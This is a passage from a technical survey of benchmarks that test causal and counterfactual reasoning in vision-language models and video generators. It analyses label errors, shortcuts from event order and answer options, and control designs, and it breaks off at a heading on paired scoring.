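Simulated scenes need not look like toys. In *CausalSpatial*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) rendered furnished rooms, fruit bowls and billiard tables, with more than 50 types of object. A model sees one still image and a description of a movement. The physics engine in Blender, a 3D graphics program, carries out the movement, and the answer comes from checking which surfaces meet. People then verify each item. There are four tasks:

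- **Collision:** will a toy car hit something if it drives forward, and would removing an object prevent that?
- **Compatibility:** will a falling banana fit into the box below it?
- **Occlusion:** will moving a chair reveal or hide the plant behind it?
- **Trajectory:** will the ball go into the goal or the pocket?

Some collision questions contain a backup cause. For example, one question is whether removing a vase with green plants is enough to keep a car from hitting anything. The answer is no, because a yellow vase would also have to be removed.

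People averaged 84%. GPT-5 scored highest of the 15 models, at 54%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking both scored about 50.5%. In the table, level 1 concerns one pair of objects and level 2 concerns several objects at once.

| Task | GPT-5, level 1 | People, level 1 | GPT-5, level 2 | People, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 49.7% | 86.8% | 40.9% | 78.6% |
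| Compatibility | 61.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% | 97.2% |
| Occlusion | 59.3% | 92.5% | 63.0% | 97.5% |
| Trajectory | 54.2% | 82.5% | 65.0% | 62.5% |

Ma and colleagues put random guessing at 28.6%, but that figure includes guesses of "not sure", an option that is never correct. The level 1 questions they print have only two other answers, such as yes and no, and GPT-5 almost never chose "not sure". If the right answers are roughly balanced, guessing between those two would score about 50% at level 1. GPT-5 averaged 54.0% at that level, and on collisions between two objects it did no better than guessing between the two answers.

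Ma and colleagues attribute the failures to how the models reason in words. They argue that the models usually identify the objects and their positions, but then write a long explanation that relies less and less on the picture and more on what is typical of such objects, and early mistakes about the layout grow as the text goes on. In one case, a model failed to account for a toy car directly in front of a wooden calendar. In another, it concluded that a banana was longer than the box was deep, contrary to the image.

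These examples show that drift happens, but not that it accounts for most of the gap. If written reasoning were the main problem, more of it should lower scores. The "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL scored slightly lower than the ordinary version at 8 billion parameters (42.7% versus 43.5%), but higher at 30 billion (50.5% versus 45.8%). Many of the same errors also fit a simpler explanation, that the models misjudge distances and directions from a single picture.

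Ma and colleagues also tried to replace verbal reasoning with pictures. Their system, COW, has a VLM locate the moving object and estimate its direction. It then computes a path and passes it to a video generator. The VLM receives the first three generated frames along with the question. This raised the score of the ordinary 30-billion-parameter Qwen model by 2.4 points on collisions and 2.2 on trajectories, but lowered it slightly on occlusion, where the decisive moment often comes after the third frame. In some generated clips, objects fell sideways because the VLM had misjudged which way was down.

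That error is a good reason not to take right answers from generated video. The generator produces a continuation that looks plausible given its training and instructions, and this can include a ball passing a post it should have hit. Generated clips can still serve as question material if a simulator or a person supplies the answer. They are also a cheap way to get scenes nobody could film safely.

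### Real footage and machine-drawn graphs

Events in real footage, by contrast, certainly obey physics, but nobody can run them again. *DMC-CF*, from May 2026, is the most elaborate attempt to get many counterfactual questions out of such footage, with 1,614 videos and about 15,000 questions. CausalVQA, an earlier benchmark, also uses real footage but is much smaller. The instructions behind DMC-CF mention a block that slides along a rough wooden board and stops, which can serve as an example throughout the procedure.

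1. People select clips from sites such as YouTube, with an average length of nine seconds. The clips should have clean backgrounds, few cuts and an intuitive cause. The guidelines reject a coin collision that only an analysis of forces could explain.
2. Annotators mark when each event happens, describe it and write counterfactual questions with answers. For example: if the board were perfectly smooth, would the block slide off the end? Yes. Turned into yes/no form, all 5,317 of these questions have the answer "yes".
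3. A VLM draws a causal graph from the clip and the annotations. It contains conditions (the block starts out moving to the right), rules (friction slows things down), intermediate results (the block slows) and a final result (it stops on the board).
4. The VLM redraws the graph for the annotator's assumption. With a smooth board, the block keeps its speed and slides off.
5. The VLM changes a second condition so that an intermediate result fails. If the board were smooth *and* the block started at rest, would it slide off? The stored answer is now "no".
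6. To balance the answers, the designers also insert facts that were true all along. Adding one to the annotator's assumption leaves the answer at "yes". Using one in place of the assumption gives "no", because the question then describes the original video.

People wrote the first third of the questions. For the remaining 10,000, a machine generated the causal graphs and wrote the changes. CounterVQA also depends on machine-generated causal graphs.

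Backup causes can lead to wrong answers at step 5. The stored "no" assumes that breaking one link in the chain prevents the final result. But if the real board slopes slightly and the graph omits the slope, a block on a perfectly smooth board will slide off even from rest, so the right answer is "yes". The more cluttered the scene, the more likely the graph is to miss a second cause of the same result.

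| Model | One change, answer "yes" | One change, answer "no" | Two changes, answer "yes" | Two changes, answer "no" | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.3% | 88.2% | 73.7% | 53.1% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 84.4% | 80.2% | 71.0% | 39.0% | 73.7% |
| Claude 4 | 72.6% | 85.0% | 69.9% | 46.4% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.9% | 90.5% | 61.2% | 49.3% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 42.8% | 92.4% | 28.5% | 68.1% | 61.5% |

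The questions in the "one change, answer no" column actually change nothing, so a model can answer them from what it saw, and all five models do well there. The two columns for two changes are more informative when read together. GPT-5.2 said "yes" to 61% of the questions where "yes" was right and to 51% of those where it was wrong, so it barely told them apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, with 74% and 47%. The Instruct version of Qwen said "yes" slightly more often when the answer was "no" (32% against 29%). Its 68% in the last "no" column, the best of the five, comes from a habit of saying "no". The designers also suspect that the model may answer "no" as soon as an assumption conflicts with the video.

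The comparison between models is also uneven, because Gemini and Qwen received the video files while GPT-5.2 and Claude 4 received one frame every two seconds, or about five frames of an average clip. Scores also depend on which VLM drew the graphs. On questions with two changes, Gemini scored 62.1% when Gemini had drawn the graphs and 56.1% when Qwen had. All five models are older than the flagship models of late 2026, so the scores show what models could do in early 2026, not what is possible now.

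The designers had people rate 50 of the questions from step 5 on two scales from 1 to 5. The first scale measures how much a question depends on the video, from 1 (common sense is enough) to 5 (only a viewer who fully understood the clip could answer). The average was 3.2, close to the level defined as needing part of the events or relationships in the clip. The second scale measures freedom from invented content, and the average was 4.1. Neither scale measures whether the stored answer is right. The scores of around 50% in the last "no" column are therefore hard to interpret, because wrong labels would lower them just as weak reasoning would. If two people answered a few hundred of these questions independently, without seeing the graph, their answers would show how much of the shortfall comes from the models' errors.

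### Finding out where an answer went wrong

A model may answer a counterfactual question wrongly because it missed an event, misunderstood how events are connected, or misjudged the effects of the change. In *Reasoning is All You Need for Video Generalization*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2025) tried to separate such errors with COVER, a benchmark of 2,923 question pairs. Each pair has an ordinary question about a video, a counterfactual version, and one or more sub-questions about what a model must get right to reach the answer.

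| Model | Ordinary questions | Counterfactual questions | Sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 70.3% | 45.9% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (early 2025) | 77.2% | 46.9% | 62.9% |
| InternVL2.5-78B (late 2024) | 76.7% | 59.5% | 67.2% |

The sub-questions are useful when matched with their counterfactual questions. InternVL2.5-78B got the counterfactual question right 62.9% of the time when it answered a sub-question correctly, and 56.7% of the time when it didn't. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figures were 56.5% and 45.0%. Correct sub-answers do predict success, as Zhou and colleagues stress, but the difference is small for steps that are supposed to be necessary. A model that gets a necessary step wrong but still reaches the right answer more than half the time is probably guessing or using a shortcut.

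Another of their experiments isolated the final step by giving the models the correct answers to the sub-questions. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 51.5% to 68.1% and InternVL2.5-78B's from 59.5% to 68.3%, while InternVL2.5-8B did not improve. The two models that improved still got about a third of the answers wrong, so much of their difficulty lay in combining facts they had been given.

COVER's counterfactual questions are not always causal. In the example that Zhou and colleagues print, a boy blows up a balloon and then lets the air out, and the model must say whether he does so in that order if the sequence of actions in the video is reversed. The answer is certain because it follows from the edit. But the edit changes only the recording, and no one can actually let the air out of a balloon before blowing it up. To answer, a model needs to track order but doesn't need to know anything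 about causes. The sub-questions in this example also include the reversal, so a wrong sub-answer could mean that the model misread the video or that it failed to reverse the sequence. Asking first what happens in the original video would distinguish these errors.

*SocialReasonBench*, from August 2026, uses wrong answers to locate errors. Its clips come from *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game in which the player's choices lead to different scenes. In one, a negotiator on a rooftop can send a police helicopter away or let it stay. A model is shown the clip where he sends it away and has to say what would have happened if he had refused. The right answer is that the hostage-taker grows more agitated, because that is what happens in the game's other branch. The game offers a fixed list of choices and has a scene for each, which settles what a person would have done instead. However, the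 game's writers decided how everyone reacts, and a real hostage-taker might not care about the helicopter.

Only 50 of the 532 questions are counterfactual. Gemini 3 Pro got 62% of them right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 56% and GPT-4o 50%, compared with 88% for people and 17% for random guessing among six options. With so few questions, the 95% interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 48% to 74%, so the order of the three models could easily change. The gap between the models and people is more secure, because the interval for people starts at 76%. The labels look sound. A reader can check the answers to 58% of the counterfactual questions directly against the screen or the game's flowchart, and the rest follow from the script. When five members of the team answered 50 questions of all kinds without seeing the labels, their majority agreed with the stored answer on 49.

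Each of the five wrong options represents one kind of mistake: reading too much into a visible gesture, inventing an event, exaggerating an action's social meaning, importing outside knowledge, or blaming a person's character for what the situation caused. On the helicopter question, GPT-4o chose the option about the downdraught from the rotors, which is plausible in real police operations but irrelevant to this story. Across the benchmark, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often chose the options based on outside knowledge or visible gestures, whereas a smaller open model more often chose invented events. Since every question has one wrong option of each kind, a model that errs at random would choose each kind in 20% of its errors, and only a clear departure from that figure points to a particular weakness. Even then, one kind of option may attract more errors because its wording is more convincing.

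## Separating causal dependence from order in time

Even if a benchmark's answer key is entirely correct, a model can get many answers right from the order of events alone. A model that calls every earlier event a cause of the later one will be right whenever the two are causally linked, so its score depends on how common such links are in the test set.

Suppose each item shows two successive events, and the question is whether the second depended on the first. A model that follows the order rule answers "yes" every time, so its accuracy equals b, the share of items with a causal link. Some benchmarks instead report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of linked pairs that get a "yes"). The order rule has precision b and recall 1, so its F1 is 2b / (1 + b). A more capable model might solve a share k of the items and use the rule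 for the rest, for an accuracy of k + (1 − k) × b. The last column of the table gives the value of k that produces 90% accuracy.

| Pairs with a causal link | Accuracy of the order rule | F1 of the order rule | Accuracy of always answering "no" | Items a model must work out to score 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.89 | 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.67 | 50% | 80% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.33 | 80% | 87.5% |

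If only 20% of the pairs are causally linked, the order rule fails, but a model can still reach 90% by working out half the items and answering "no" to the rest. With equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, always answering "yes" or always answering "no" scores only 50%.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MECD+*, cite an earlier finding that only about ten percent of event pairs in everyday video are causal. Benchmark designers rarely keep that rate, because they want causal content. Chen and colleagues dropped any video in which at least two of five annotators saw no more than one causal chain, which removed 43.5% of the candidates from one source, 24.3% from another and 74.2% from a third. In the remaining videos, causal and non-causal pairs are about equally common, but neighbouring events are more likely to be causally linked than distant ones. A model could therefore still score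 above chance by naming the nearest earlier event as the cause.

### A crossed design

To prevent this, a designer can vary when an event happens independently of whether the outcome depends on it. Two clips illustrate the main combinations. In the first, a phone rings, a dog hits a table and a cup falls. In the second, a boy opens a tap over a plugged sink, a phone rings and the sink overflows. In each item, the model must judge whether the outcome would have happened without one of the earlier events.

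| Position of the event | Outcome depends on it | Outcome does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Last event before the outcome | The dog hits the table (first clip) | The phone rings (second clip) |
| Earlier, with another event in between | The boy opens the tap (second clip) | The phone rings (first clip) |
| After the outcome | Impossible | The cup falls, and then the phone rings |

With equal numbers of items in the top four cells, a model scores 50% if it always names the last event as a cause, every earlier event, or none. Adding as many items from the bottom row as there are in each of those cells would raise all three scores to 60%, so a benchmark should score that row separately. The phone also has to be a real cause in some other clips, such as one where it wakes a baby. Otherwise a model could learn that phones never cause anything.

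The right-hand column should include several kinds of independence:

- **Coincidences.** The phone happens to ring just before the flood. CounterVQA's adjacent but independent events also belong here.
- **Common causes.** A gust of wind moves a curtain and then tips over a vase. The curtain's movement predicts the fall, but holding the curtain still would not save the vase.
- **Pre-empted causes.** A girl throws a ball at a vase, but a cat knocks it over before the ball arrives. The throw came first and could have broken the vase, yet it had no effect on the fall.

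The ball in the last example is a backup cause, so whether the cat caused the fall is again a separate question from whether the fall would have happened anyway.

Ordinary footage mostly fills two of the four main cells, with causes just before their outcomes and irrelevant events further back. Someone editing a clip of the flood would probably cut the phone call and shorten the wait, which would empty the cell for coincidences and make the tap the last event before the flood. A common cause of two events is often invisible, like the wind, and few people film a pre-empted cause. Filtering can make the gap worse. *MECD* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) excluded videos of unconnected steps, such as washing hands and shaving, from the first version of its dataset, although they could have supplied neighbouring events without a causal link.

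If only the two common cells remain, a model that always blames the last event scores 100%, even with balanced labels. The effect on a less extreme model can also be large. Suppose a model answers "yes, the outcome depended on it" at these rates:

| Position of the event | Outcome depends on it | Outcome does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Last event before the outcome | 95% | 70% |
| Earlier | 50% | 15% |

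This model scores 90% on ordinary footage, with half the items in each of the two common cells, but 65% on the full design. At a fixed position, real dependence raises its rate of "yes" answers by 30 points on average, while moving an event into last place raises it by 50 points. The model does detect dependence, but position affects its answers more. With 100 items per cell, the margin of error on each of these differences is up to about 10 points, so a small benchmark can detect only large effects.

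Simulated or staged videos can fill the missing cells. Splicing an irrelevant event into existing footage takes less work, but the videos in every cell then need similar cuts so that a model can't use the cuts as a cue.

Editing can also make the order on screen differ from the order in which events happened. A film may show the flooded kitchen first and the boy at the tap later, in a flashback. *Put the World Back* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models that explain changes in a series of measurements. The models should match a change to the event with the right timestamp, not the event nearest in the text. Timestamps also show how long an effect took, which order alone does not. If each shot showed a clock, a video benchmark could present causes after their effects and still have definite answers.

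Before concluding that a model relies on order, a designer should check that the model detects it. *EgoIntent* (2026), a benchmark about what people in a clip are doing, why, and what comes next, compared ordered frames with the same frames shuffled. Only one of four models, Molmo2-8B, did significantly better with the right order, by 2.4 points. Qwen3-VL-32B did 7.4 points better with the last frame alone than with the whole clip. The result may depend on the task, since *Causality Matters* (2025) reports that reversing a clip also reversed the pattern of which frames influenced the answer. (The "causality" in that title refers to how information flows through the network, not to causes in the scene.) The bottom row of the crossed design directly checks whether a model detects order.

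### Swapping cause and effect in the wording

A still photograph doesn't show the order of events, so any test of causal direction that uses one has to rely on something else. *What's Missing in Vision-Language Models?* (Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) relies on the wording of captions. It takes "why" questions from two older image benchmarks and turns each question and answer into a pair of captions that differ only in which event causes the other. For a photograph of a woman in the rain, one caption says that the rain causes her to hold an umbrella, and the other says that the umbrella causes the rain. The resulting tests, VQA-Causal and VCR-Causal, have 1,947 and 3,511 images. Each image has 12 caption pairs, each with a different causal expression, such as "is due to" or "leads to".

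| Model | VQA-Causal | VCR-Causal |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.0% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.7% | 47.3% |
| NegCLIP | 50.9% | 51.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 58.1% | 57.2% |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B (text only) | 50.9% | 56.0% |
| People | 99.2% | 98.2% |

Failure to recognize what the images show does not explain these scores. In a companion test, nine models that rate how well a caption fits an image had to pick the two true descriptions of objects and activities from a set of four. They succeeded on 72% to 96% of the images, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

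NegCLIP, one of the caption-rating models, apparently gives higher ratings to captions that mention the effect first, whatever the expression means. On VQA-Causal, it averages about 65% for the seven expressions that put the effect first ("the umbrella is due to the rain") but 31% for the five that put the cause first ("the rain leads to the umbrella"). The high and low scores nearly cancel out in its overall score of 50.9%.

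A model that always chose the effect-first caption would score 7/12, or 58.3%, and one that always chose the cause-first caption would score 41.7%. The best and worst models in the table score within about half a point of these figures, respectively, on VQA-Causal. That could be a coincidence, but it makes the scores for individual expressions more informative than the average.

Weng and colleagues also trained NegCLIP on "hard negatives", which are wrong captions that differ from the right ones only in causal direction. The training data used 4,891 questions from VQA's training set and ten of the twelve expressions. Average accuracy rose from 50.9% to 61.5% on VQA-Causal and from 51.3% to 57.4% on VCR-Causal, which was not used in training. Most of the gain on VQA-Causal came from the cause-first expressions, whose average rose from 31% to 52%. The training therefore largely removed a bias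 and left the model near chance on those expressions. On "owe to", one of the two expressions left out of training, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 56.5%.

They attribute the weakness to training data, since explicit causal expressions appear in only 0.08% of the captions they sampled from one large image dataset and 0.01% of those from another. This explanation is plausible for models like NegCLIP, which learn language from captions, but less convincing for Qwen3-VL or LLaVA, whose language models were also trained on large amounts of ordinary text.

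Compared with the crossed design, both benchmarks test only the direction of a causal link. Every item contains such a link, so a model never has to recognise a coincidence. A person also does not need the photograph to know that umbrellas do not cause rain. A higher score would mainly show that a model understands causal expressions and knows familiar facts, which is the weakest claim a designer might want to support.

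### Putting steps in order

Recipes and repair videos seem well suited to testing dependence, because some steps need the results of earlier ones. *ISO-BENCH* (Sadana, Lal and Zhou, 2025) has 764 items built from such videos. A model is given two to four written steps from the start or end of a plan and a picture of one step, and is asked whether the pictured step must come before or after a written one. The best F1, averaged over "yes" and "no" items, was 0.57 without step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4o) and 0.62 with it (o3). Humans scored 0.98, and random guessing would score about 0.5.

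Sadana and colleagues describe the labels as causal dependence, but they chose the pictures in a way that ties the labels closely to position. According to their appendix, the candidates for "yes" show one of the three steps just outside the written excerpt, and the candidates for "no" show a step inside it. Annotators then accepted or rejected each pair. Suppose the excerpt ends with putting cutlets in the oven, and the next step in the video is making a garnish. The cook could make the garnish first, so the right answer to "must it come after?" is no. Yet this pair could enter the benchmark only as a "yes", or not at all, because the selection method leaves out "no" examples in which the pictured step is just outside the excerpt but doesn't depend on it.

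The procedure also creates a shortcut, since a model could answer "no" whenever the picture matches a written step and "yes" otherwise. The main text contradicts the appendix by describing every picture as coming from outside the excerpt. Inspecting the ISO-Bench items would show which account is right. Either way, the question tests precedence. The low scores show that these models, all released by April 2025, had trouble placing a pictured step in a plan, but the scores are weak evidence about causal reasoning.

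*VCRBench* (Sarkar and Etemad, 2025) tests whether a model can restore the order of shuffled clips from a procedure, such as making lemonade. It groups consecutive steps that don't depend on each other, so the model doesn't have to order them. The 365 videos have three to seven steps each. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking put 58.0% of them entirely in order, compared with 96.4% for people and 7.8% for random guessing. Because the clips are shuffled, a model can't rely on the order on screen, as it can in most benchmarks. But a model that recognises the clips can still work out their order from its knowledge of recipes.

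One of their experiments suggests this is what happens. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 29.0% when it did everything at once, and 49.9% when it first described each clip and then sorted the written descriptions. Giving it the video again while it sorted lowered the score slightly, to 46.6%.

Knowledge of the usual order can override what a video shows. *What Happens When* (2025) asked Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini to list the events of instructional videos in the order shown, before and after shuffling them. When a model was right about the original video but wrong about the shuffled one, it gave the same order both times in more than 78% of cases. The models inferred order from plausible causes, which reverses the confound of inferring causes from order. A model that makes this mistake would still score well on a benchmark that uses correct ordering as evidence of causal reasoning, as long as the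 videos follow the usual order.

*TimeCausality* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can tell which of two pictures shows the earlier state of an object, such as a fresh banana and an overripe one. Each of the 700 pairs appears in both orders. GPT-4o-mini was right 98.6% of the time in one order and 1.4% in the other, so it almost always picked the same position. GPT-4o got both orders right for 43.4% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing independently each time. Showing each pair in both orders is an easy control for any benchmark with paired images to adopt.

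However, the earlier picture is always a real photograph and the later one an edited copy, so a model could succeed by detecting the editing, without knowing anything about bananas. The task also offers no competing causes. It tests whether a model knows the direction of an irreversible change, and a model can know that bananas turn brown without knowing why.

### Finding the causes among earlier events

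MECD comes closer to the crossed design. A model receives a video of 4 to 11 events, with a written description of each, and must mark which earlier events caused the last one. GPT-4 proposed the labels, and five annotators corrected them by majority vote. Each video has at least two causes among the earlier events, so a model that marks only the event just before the outcome is never fully correct. The dataset also includes events that precede others without causing them. For instance, adding oil to a pan often precedes adding vegetables, but the cook could have added the vegetables without the oil.

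All the candidate causes in MECD come before the outcome, so a model that marks every earlier event as a cause would be right about half the time. The event just before the outcome is more often a cause than the others. MECD scores should therefore be compared with two baselines, marking every event and marking only the nearest one.

The labels do not capture every causal dependence. In one example, a large brown dog enters a room and later runs towards the camera. Chen and colleagues count the entrance as a precondition, not a cause. But the run depends on the entrance, because the dog would not have run towards the camera if it had stayed outside. A model that called the entrance a cause for this reason would lose the point. Both readings are defensible, but the instructions for models and annotators have to specify which one the benchmark uses.

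Chen and colleagues also built a model based on the economist Clive Granger's idea that an earlier event counts as a cause if knowing about it improves the prediction of a later one. The model hides one event at a time and measures how much its prediction of the outcome changes. A common cause can mislead this test. If wind moves a curtain and knocks over a vase, seeing the curtain move improves the prediction that the vase will fall. Chen and colleagues argue that a video is a complete and deterministic system, and they add corrections for events that act through others. But a camera doesn't record the wind, so the video leaves out the common cause that the test needs to account for.

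### Playing the video backwards

Reversal seems an easy way to separate time from cause, because it works on any video. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *YoCausal*, apply it to video generators, which are models that produce footage from text. Many of these are diffusion models, meaning that they learn to remove random noise from videos. Xie and colleagues use this skill to measure how probable a video is to the generator:

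1. Take a real clip and a reversed copy.
2. Add the same noise to both, at ten different levels.
3. Measure the generator's error in removing the noise. A larger error indicates that the generator treats the video as less probable.
4. Compute the Reverse Surprise Index (RSI), the share of clips whose reversed copy gives the larger error. Guessing would give 50%.
5. Compute the Causality Cognition Index (CCI), the RSI for clips with a visible cause and effect minus the RSI for the other clips. Gemini 3.0 Pro sorts the clips into the two groups.

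The subtraction is meant to isolate causation. Reversing a clip of a car on a motorway breaks only the usual direction of time, while reversing a clip of a hammer shattering a vase also puts the effect before its cause. If a generator has learned about causes, reversal should raise its error more often on clips like the vase's.

| Model | RSI, all clips | RSI, causal clips | RSI, other clips | CCI |
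|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video-2B | 58.9% | 58.0% | 58.2% | −0.2 |
| Wan2.1-14B | 53.2% | 54.8% | 48.9% | 5.9 |
| HunyuanVideo | 52.1% | 51.2% | 51.4% | −0.3 |
| People | 79.1% | 85.1% | 76.4% | 8.7 |

When people take the test, they judge which version runs backwards, and this judgement replaces the error. LTX-Video-2B has the highest RSI of the 13 generators but a CCI of about zero, so a generator can be sensitive to time's direction without responding more strongly to reversed causes. Wan2.1-14B has the highest CCI, but with 1,232 clips in total, the standard error of a CCI is about 3 points, so its lead over a generator with a CCI of 3 or 4 is uncertain.

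The causal clips used for the CCI may also contain more irreversible events than the non-causal ones, a problem that adding more clips would not fix. A vase that reassembles itself is a much clearer sign of reversed time than a car driving backwards, whether or not the viewer thinks about causes. Xie and colleagues checked that the two groups have similar amounts of motion, but one group could still look odder in reverse. They acknowledge that their method fails for a Newton's cradle, a row of hanging steel balls that knock against each other. The collisions are causal, but the video looks nearly the same in both directions.

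Some of the RSI results suggest that other features of the footage also affect the error. On 500 clips of everyday events, eleven of the thirteen generators treated the reversed copy as more probable more than 60% of the time. HunyuanVideo did so for 74% of these clips but for only 13.5% of the clips of human actions. A rate of 74% on 500 clips is far too high for chance, although Xie and colleagues describe such results as no preference or a slight inverse one. The ranking of the generators has some outside support, since it agrees fairly well with people's judgements of which generators' videos show more plausible causes and effects (a rank correlation of 0.67).

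None of this carries over directly to VLMs, because the two indices measure how well a generator removes noise from footage, and most VLMs have no comparable error. A generator could assign a low probability to a reversed clip without being able to answer questions about it, and a VLM could correctly explain why vases don't reassemble themselves but fail to notice that a clip runs backwards. The nearest equivalent is to use the forward and reversed clips as a minimal pair and ask a VLM questions about both. But reversal changes both the order of events and the apparent direction of causation, so it cannot fill the cells of the crossed design that require changing one without the other.

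### When common sense answers the causal items

*From Vision to Language* (Testa, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found a large gap between models' scores on causal and temporal questions. If the models answered causal questions by tracking the order of events, the two scores should rise and fall together. The paper tested two small models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, on pairs of Italian sentences about 100 videos, with 1,600 causal pairs and 1,600 temporal pairs. One sentence in each pair is true, and the other changes a single detail. In one causal pair, the first sentence says a girl is upset because of a cockroach, and the second says it is because of a loud noise. In one temporal pair, a girl hands over a pizza right after cutting it in the first sentence and before cutting it in the second.

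The researchers can ask a model to name option A or B, or calculate which full sentence it gives the higher probability. The table gives Qwen's score first and LLaVA's second.

| Type of pair | Naming A or B | Sentence probability, with video | Sentence probability, without video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 84%, 83% | 81%, 81% | 62%, 66% |
| Spatial | 69%, 69% | 67%, 68% | 54%, 55% |
| Temporal | 77%, 73% | 43%, 44% | 39%, 38% |

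The temporal scores fall below chance only when sentence probability is used for scoring, and much of the drop comes from wording. When the true sentence used "while", as in about a third of the temporal pairs, Qwen gave it the higher probability only 13% of the time and LLaVA 17%, even with the video. Leaving those pairs out would raise the temporal scores to about 58% and 57%. Without the video, the two models gave true sentences with "before" the higher probability 82% and 75% of the time, but those with "after" only 42% and 36%. A benchmark that scores by sentence probability should therefore use each time expression equally often in true and false sentences.

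Testa and colleagues also blocked the paths that carry information from the video to the words of the prompt. Blocking them for the whole prompt lowered accuracy on causal pairs by 15.5 points for Qwen and 12.6 for LLaVA. Blocking them for the instruction alone changed accuracy by less than a point, so the models mainly used the video while reading the two options. Nouns were among the words that depended most on the video, and verbs mattered more in temporal pairs than elsewhere. This pattern would make sense if the models often answered causal pairs by looking for the objects named in them.

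Testa and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. A model may need only common sense and a telling detail from a single frame to solve a causal pair, but it has to keep track of a sequence to solve a temporal one. If a cockroach is visible and nothing in the clip looks noisy, the girl's distress is easy to explain without knowing what happened first. The high causal scores therefore do not show that these models can distinguish causes from earlier events, because many items may not require a model to identify either.

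The crossed design can have the same problem. A model might answer the flooded-sink question correctly without following the clip, because it knows that taps cause floods and phones don't. Plausibility therefore has to vary independently of position and dependence. In one clip, a cockroach could run across the floor behind a girl, where she can't see it, just before she drops her ice cream and starts to cry. In a matching clip, she holds on to the ice cream, sees the cockroach and cries. Both clips contain a cockroach, an ice cream and a crying girl, and the same question applies to both: would she have cried without the cockroach? Common sense still helps a model interpret what she sees and how she reacts, but common sense alone can't give the right answer for both clips.

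## Blocking answers that do not need the video

Pairs like the two cockroach clips take a lot of work to film or simulate. A benchmark builder can save some of that work by running easier controls first, starting with no video and gradually adding more.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, ran controls of this kind on 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks, using up to 300 questions from each. They compared the score on each partial input with the score on the full test, in which Gemini 3.5 Flash normally saw 32 frames. They say a benchmark "breaks" at the first level where a model with partial input scores within five points of the full score or above it.

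| What the model receives | Benchmarks that break here |
|---|---|
| Answer options only | 17 |
| Question and options | 13 |
| The same, plus other questions with their answers | 5 |
| One frame, or captions of the frames | 27 |
| Shuffled frames, or a tenth of the video | 15 |
| Unbroken at every level | 38 |

A benchmark can break because the partial input reveals the answers, or because the full test is too hard. If Gemini gets only 29% of four-option questions right with the video, random guessing, at 25%, comes within five points of that score. Song and colleagues found that breaks on the options alone were especially common where the full score was close to chance. A builder should therefore look at both scores as well as the gap between them.

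### From no video to shuffled frames

The text-only baseline finds questions that a model can answer from general knowledge or wording. In the audit, models given only the question and options scored up to 71 points above chance, and on four benchmarks they beat the model that had the video. The share of benchmarks that failed this text-only test rose from 19% among those released up to 2024 to 34% among those from 2025 and 2026. Song and colleagues suspect that language models, which now write many of the questions, leave clues to the answer in the text.

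A low score from a text-only model shows only that this particular model found no shortcut, so the benchmark's builder should use a strong, current model and tell it to guess. A model that isn't told to guess may decline to answer and score below chance, which makes the benchmark seem less open to shortcuts than it is.

Deleting every question that the blind model gets right also removes sound questions. A guess on a five-option question is right one time in five, so the filter deletes about a fifth of the questions that have no leak. If the same model repeats its answers, it scores 0% on the remaining questions because the ones it got right were deleted. That score is not evidence that the benchmark is clean, so a different blind model has to check them.

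The single-frame control finds questions about objects, places and poses that need no video. One frame came within five points of the full score on 8 of the 78 benchmarks that Song and colleagues tested this way. Captions of the 32 frames, written by a small model that had not seen the question, did so on 23. A filter based on captions can therefore catch items that a single frame misses. (Part of the difference may come from the readers, since Claude Opus 5 read the captions and Gemini read the frames.)

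The choice of frame matters too. A random frame from the middle of a clip may show a cup on a table, while the last frame shows the cup in pieces. Benchmark builders should test the first and last frames as well as a random one, and tell the model which frame it is given.

Shuffling keeps all the frames but removes their order. On the 51 benchmarks that Song and colleagues tested with shuffled frames, models kept a median of 96% of their full score. When models saw only one continuous tenth of the video, they kept 78%. On six of 15 benchmarks described in their papers as tests of temporal reasoning, models kept more than 90% of their score when the frames were shuffled.

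If shuffling a video's frames barely changes a model's score, order may still matter, because the model can often work out the original sequence, for example by inferring that a broken cup comes after a whole one. A large drop shows that the answers depend on order, but a model that simply names the preceding event as the cause would show the same drop.

### Balancing the options

The options can reveal the answer even without the question. Claude Opus 5, given only the options, scored up to 63 points above chance, and options alone raised accuracy significantly on 78 of the 115 benchmarks. Right answers may be longer than wrong ones, more carefully qualified, or more often in one position. If the right answer is the longest of four options in 40% of the questions, a model that always picks the longest scores 40% instead of the 25% expected by chance.

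To prevent this, the right answer should appear equally often in each position and at each rank when the options are sorted by length. Yes/no questions should have as many "yes" answers as "no" answers within each question type, not just overall. When generating training questions, *V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) also balances the probability a language model assigns to each option without the video.

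Balancing the answer options prevents a model from gaining an advantage through fixed habits, such as always choosing the longest option, but it can still use general knowledge to guess. "The glass broke" and "the glass floated" have the same length and can appear equally often as right answers, yet a model without the video can still pick the one that usually follows a fall. Balancing also doesn't stop a model from changing its answer when the options are reordered. When Song and colleagues reordered them eight times, Qwen3-VL-8B changed its answer at least once on a median of 37% of the items.

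### Scoring in pairs

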